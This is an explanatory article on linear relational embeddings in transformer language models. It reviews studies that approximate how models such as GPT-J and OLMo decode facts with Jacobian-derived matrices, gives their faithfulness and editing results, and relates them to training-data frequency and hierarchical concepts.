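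Matrices can also rotate vectors, as the step from one month to the next requires, or reverse a direction, which could swap *hot* and *cold*. But they can't represent every relation. Suppose subjects at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the answer A, while subjects at (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the answer B. For any W and **b**, the results for the first two subjects have the same sum as those for the other two. Then 2A = 2B, so the two answers would need the same vector.

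Before word2vec, Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (2000) represented concepts as vectors and relations as matrices, and learned both from examples of the relations. Their *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001) reported that the method generalized better than any earlier one on a task about family relationships. They designed their training procedure to produce such matrices, whereas a language model only learns to predict text.

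### A matrix made of derivatives

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for linear relational embeddings (LREs) inside GPT-J. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", **s** is the hidden state at the last token of *Miles Davis* in an early or middle layer, and **o** is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after the final layer, where the model predicts *trumpet*. The model computes **o** from **s** through a complicated function, **o** = F(**s**).

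Near any one subject, a derivative approximates this function. Since **s** and **o** each have 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, the derivative is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, called the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in **o** changes when one number in **s** changes slightly. If Jᵢ is the Jacobian at a known subject **s**ᵢ, then for a nearby subject **s**

F(**s**) ≈ F(**s**ᵢ) + Jᵢ(**s** − **s**ᵢ)

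Hernandez and colleagues calculated this at eight subjects for each relation, with the other seven subjects and their answers as examples in the prompt. Then they averaged:

W = average of Jᵢ

**b** = average of F(**s**ᵢ) − Jᵢ**s**ᵢ

If F really had the form W**s** + **b**, its Jacobian would be the same at every subject, and one subject would be enough.

The averaged matrix turned out to underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another. In four relations that they measured, the actual change was between 2.5 and 4.3 times as large as W predicted. They attribute this to layer normalization, a step that rescales hidden states and so hides the size of a change. Derivatives would also be too small if the output changes little near each subject and rapidly in between, as it did for the days of the week. Hernandez and colleagues corrected for the problem with a scaling factor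 β:

LRE(**s**) = βW**s** + **b**

They used the same β for every relation (2.25 in GPT-J). With this correction, the formula agreed with the model's top answer 59% of the time on average, compared with 43% without it (β = 1). When β is 0, the formula gives the same answer for every subject, which still agreed with the model 17% of the time.

### Predicting the answer and changing it

The study covered 47 relations with about 11,000 facts. The relations dealt with facts about people, places and companies, as well as common sense (such as the colours of fruit), grammar, and stereotypes (such as the gender associated with an occupation). GPT-J got roughly half of the facts right, and Hernandez and colleagues scored only those.

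The first score, faithfulness, is how often the formula gives the same top token as the model itself for new subjects. The second, causality, is how often the formula can be used in reverse to change the model's answer. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final state **o′** from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and calculated a change to the state for *Miles Davis*:

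Δ**s** = W⁻¹(**o′** − **o**)

An ordinary inverse doesn't work well here because if W almost discards a direction, the inverse greatly magnifies any noise in that direction. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted only the strongest directions, 17 to 243 of them depending on the relation. In the invented example, the same method changes Chile's language to Portuguese by moving Chile from (−3, 1) to (−3, −1). The latitude stays the same because the matrix contains no information about how to change it.

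These are 11 of the 47 relations in GPT-J:

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Country to language | 14 | 88% | 99% |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 69% | 86% |
| City to country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
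| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Pokémon to evolved form | 44 | 15% | 25% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half the relations. It was high for languages and antonyms, although an exact offset is algebraically impossible for either. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that faithfulness varied similarly in the newer OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for fathers.

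The number of possible answers can't fully explain why some relations fail. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations with names of people or companies as answers fail because there are so many possible names. But antonyms have about twice as many possible answers as Pokémon evolutions, and their faithfulness is more than four times as high.

Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. An answer counts as a match if its first token is right, and many university names start with *University*. OLMo-3-7B gave *University* as the first token for 54 of 91 people. Relations with only two possible answers, such as the gender of a name, are also easy to guess.

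Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, with a gap of 45 points for cities and countries. An edit can succeed even if the formula approximates the later layers poorly, because those layers still run after the edit. High causality is therefore good evidence that W identifies the part of the subject's state that determines the answer, but weaker evidence that the model's own computation is linear. For the relations that Hernandez and colleagues examined layer by layer, the edit worked about as well as replacing the subject's whole state with another subject's, such as replacing the state for *Miles Davis* with the one for *Cat Stevens*.

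### Matrix against offset

To test whether the matrix is necessary, Hernandez and colleagues compared it with a pure translation, **s** + **b**, where **b** is the average of **o** − **s** over the examples. The matrix's predictions matched the model's more often in all four groups of relations. Decoding **s** with neither a matrix nor an offset also did poorly.

This is the most direct comparison of the two formulas, but it is a hard test for an offset. The offset has to map a subject's state in an early or middle layer to the final state of a different token. If the model represents languages along one direction in the first state and another direction in the second, as in the invented example, no offset will work. The update vector that turned *China* into *Beijing* had less to change, because it acted on the last token in the final layers. A relation may therefore need a matrix to get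 from the subject's state to the final state, even if a vector is enough within the final layers.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) tests the opposite simplification, keeping the matrix and dropping **b**. It reports that the formula works very well for relations between word forms with or without **b**.

### Does the matrix just have more parameters?

In GPT-J, an offset has 4,096 parameters and a matrix has 16.8 million. With that many parameters, a matrix could fit eight examples perfectly and still fail on a ninth, so a higher score for the matrix might be only weak evidence that the relation needs one.

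But Hernandez and colleagues computed those 16.8 million numbers from the model's own derivatives rather than fitting them to the right answers. They tuned only β, the layer, and the number of directions to invert, and they tested the formula on subjects that had not contributed to the matrix. A method flexible enough to fit anything should also have worked for chief executives, but the formula reached only 6% on them.

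They also trained an ordinary linear regression on the same number of examples. It has as many parameters as the LRE but was less faithful. This shows that extra parameters alone don't help, though the comparison is uneven. A regression on eight examples can learn from at most eight directions in the subject's state, while a Jacobian contains information from the model's weights about all 4,096.

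In another control, they applied the method to the subject's starting vector, before any layer had processed it. Faithfulness was much lower, so the matrix mostly relies on information that the early layers add. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment.

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) addressed the objection by reducing the number of parameters. Separate matrices for the 47 relations need about 788 million parameters. The researchers trained a much smaller system in which all relations share one matrix that compresses subjects and another that expands the results, and only a small part in between depends on the relation. Versions with fewer than a million parameters matched the correct answers more often than the Jacobian method, which averaged 41%. A million parameters is about 21,000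 per relation, roughly five times as many as in an offset.

The comparison with the Jacobian method favours the smaller system, which trained on the correct answers to many more examples. Its results on unseen subjects are more informative. On a larger set of 79 relations, it was right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer. It did better than this baseline in 49 relations and tied in eight. So a compact map generalizes to new subjects, but its advantage over the baseline is modest.

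### When a matrix fails

A suitable matrix may exist even when faithfulness is low. The Jacobian method uses only eight subjects, and derivatives at those subjects may be a poor guide to the differences between them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) instead trained a linear map for each relation on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the other 20%. It found that subjects' hidden states linearly encode the output vectors of their answers in all five models examined. According to the paper, Hernandez and colleagues had reported a lack of such encoding for output vectors.

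Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, also trained a linear map, but to reproduce the model's probabilities rather than just its top answer. They found linear relations that the Jacobian method missed. For questions about a sentence's tense, the map's probabilities were very close to the model's in Llama-3.1-8B and noticeably less close in Gemma-2-2B. The results also depended on the layer and the question's wording. Their questions had only a few possible answers, such as *past*, *present* and *future*, so the results don't show whether a matrix could work for a relation with thousands of possible answers, such as a person's father.

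A trained map, however, may learn the task from the examples instead of revealing how the model does it. The Jacobian method is therefore a stricter test of the model's computation, though a trained map is a better test of whether the information is present.

### Correct facts behind wrong answers

Hernandez and colleagues also apply an LRE to hidden states from prompts that have nothing to do with the LRE's relation, a method they call the attribute lens. For the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", one lens gave his sport, basketball, and another gave his university, Princeton.

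They used the lens to look for the correct fact inside the model when it gave a wrong answer. Some prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," and then began the same sentence again. Others stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. Each version had 11,891 prompts, all about facts that GPT-J gets right without the distraction. The table shows how often the true answer ranked first or in the top three, both in the model's output and with the lens applied at the last mention of the subject.

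| Prompt | Output, first | Lens, first | Output, top three | Lens, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement repeated | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

The false statements changed the output much more than they changed the state for *England*, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. But the lens doesn't show that the state for *England* by itself contains *London*. The matrix comes from the derivatives of the later layers, whose weights may supply part of the link between *England* and *London*, as some attention heads did in Geva and colleagues' study.

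### The relation or the kind of answer

If each matrix represents a specific relation, the matrix for one relation should be useless for another. Christ and colleagues tested this by applying every matrix to the subjects of every other relation.

Many of the matrices were interchangeable. Three of the relations connect occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics with a gender, and the matrix for any one of them worked on the subjects of all three, with a score of about 65%. The occupation matrix even did better on characteristics than the characteristics matrix did. The matrices for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, though both scored only about 30%. Another group of matrices gave the country associated with a landmark, a language or some other subject.

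Christ and colleagues conclude that a matrix mostly extracts a broad property, such as "country" or "gender", rather than a precise relation. Some matrices do something even simpler. For example, the matrix for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives, such as *smallest*, begin with the same token as the original adjective.

The matrix encodes the kind of answer, as the averaged offset between countries and capitals does, but it also selects the part of the subject's state that distinguishes one answer from another. A stricter test would use subjects for which two relations have different answers of the same kind, such as Australia, whose capital is Canberra and whose largest city is Sydney. A matrix that only extracts "important city" would get at least one of them wrong.

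Rohweder and colleagues use a prompt that doesn't mention a relation to predict how well the relation's matrix will work. They calculated average derivatives for entities of one type, such as countries, in the prompt "[name] is known for". This gave them a ranking of tokens for each entity, and they found where the model's answer to a question about a specific relation fell in that ranking. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, a relation's LRE tended to be more faithful when the answers ranked higher (a rank correlation of 0.74). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they controlled for how common the answers were as tokens and how many subjects shared each answer.

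They take this as evidence that success depends mainly on what the subject's state already contains. The biggest exceptions were relations with few or many possible answers. The LRE for the gender of a name, which has only two possible answers, did better than predicted, while the LREs for fathers, mothers and chief executives did worse. As Rohweder and colleagues note, they chose each LRE's layer and scaling factor on the same subjects they scored, so the faithfulness scores may be somewhat inflated.

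### How often subject and answer must meet

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of these differences in the training text. They studied factual relations from the same dataset in three models, OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and its answer occurred in the same training sequence across a corpus of about two trillion tokens. They also calculated LREs at eight points during training, with a separate β for each relation.

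Causality correlated strongly (0.82) with the average number of subject-answer co-occurrences, and less strongly with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) alone. Average causality rose above 90% once the subjects and answers in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training this happened. Some relations had a good LRE after only 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total.

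The thresholds are averages over whole relations, and some relations below them also have good LREs. With only three models, the difference between OLMo-1B and the two larger models is weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples. The study is also correlational. Relations about countries are frequent, but they also differ from relations about stars or parents in other ways. Showing that frequency is the cause would require training models on texts in which the same facts occur more or less often.

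A model can also recall facts without a good LRE. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of edits made with the LRE succeeded. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model must retrieve these facts in a way that one matrix doesn't capture well.

Merullo and colleagues also reversed the prediction and estimated word frequencies from LRE quality. For relations left out of the fitting, their estimates of how often an answer appears in the training data were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their estimates of how often a subject and answer appear together were barely better than guessing the average. Occasional estimates were far off, such as one for the constellation Boötes that was 346 times too high.

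### A separate matrix for each level

Hierarchies are a problem for matrices as well as offsets. A dog is both a mammal and an animal, but a matrix gives only one result for *dog*. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a separate matrix for each level. For example, one matrix maps Osaka to Japan, and another maps Japan to Eastern Asia.

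They calculated the matrices from derivatives, then inverted them to get a vector for each broader concept, such as "part of Japan". To classify Osaka, they chose the concept whose vector had the largest dot product with Osaka's hidden state. They tested the method on different branches of each hierarchy from those used to calculate the matrices. For locations, they calculated the matrices from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

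The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels. The first method uses the average state of a concept's members as the concept's vector, and the second is a trained linear classifier.

| Domain | Average of members | Classifier | Matrices | Successful edits, matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41% | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 29% | 36% | 52% | 35% |
| People | 47% | 63% | 89% | 65% |
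| Organizations | 35% | 72% | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 44% | 55% | 72% | 57% |

The matrices did best in every domain, even though the classifier was trained on part of the test data. Sakata and colleagues used only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test, so the scores don't measure how much of a hierarchy the model knows.

The edits are a form of vector arithmetic. To move Paris to Germany, they take the state for *Paris* in every layer, subtract the vector for "part of France" and add the one for "part of Germany". The matrix is needed only to find these two vectors. An edit counts as successful if *Germany* becomes more likely than *France*. This is an easier standard than that of Hernandez and colleagues, who required the new answer to be the model's top prediction.

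The method worked best when Sakata and colleagues kept only 150 to 250 of each matrix's several thousand directions. These directions differed between domains, such as locations and people. But the concepts were arranged similarly within them, with the levels of one hierarchy matching those of another.
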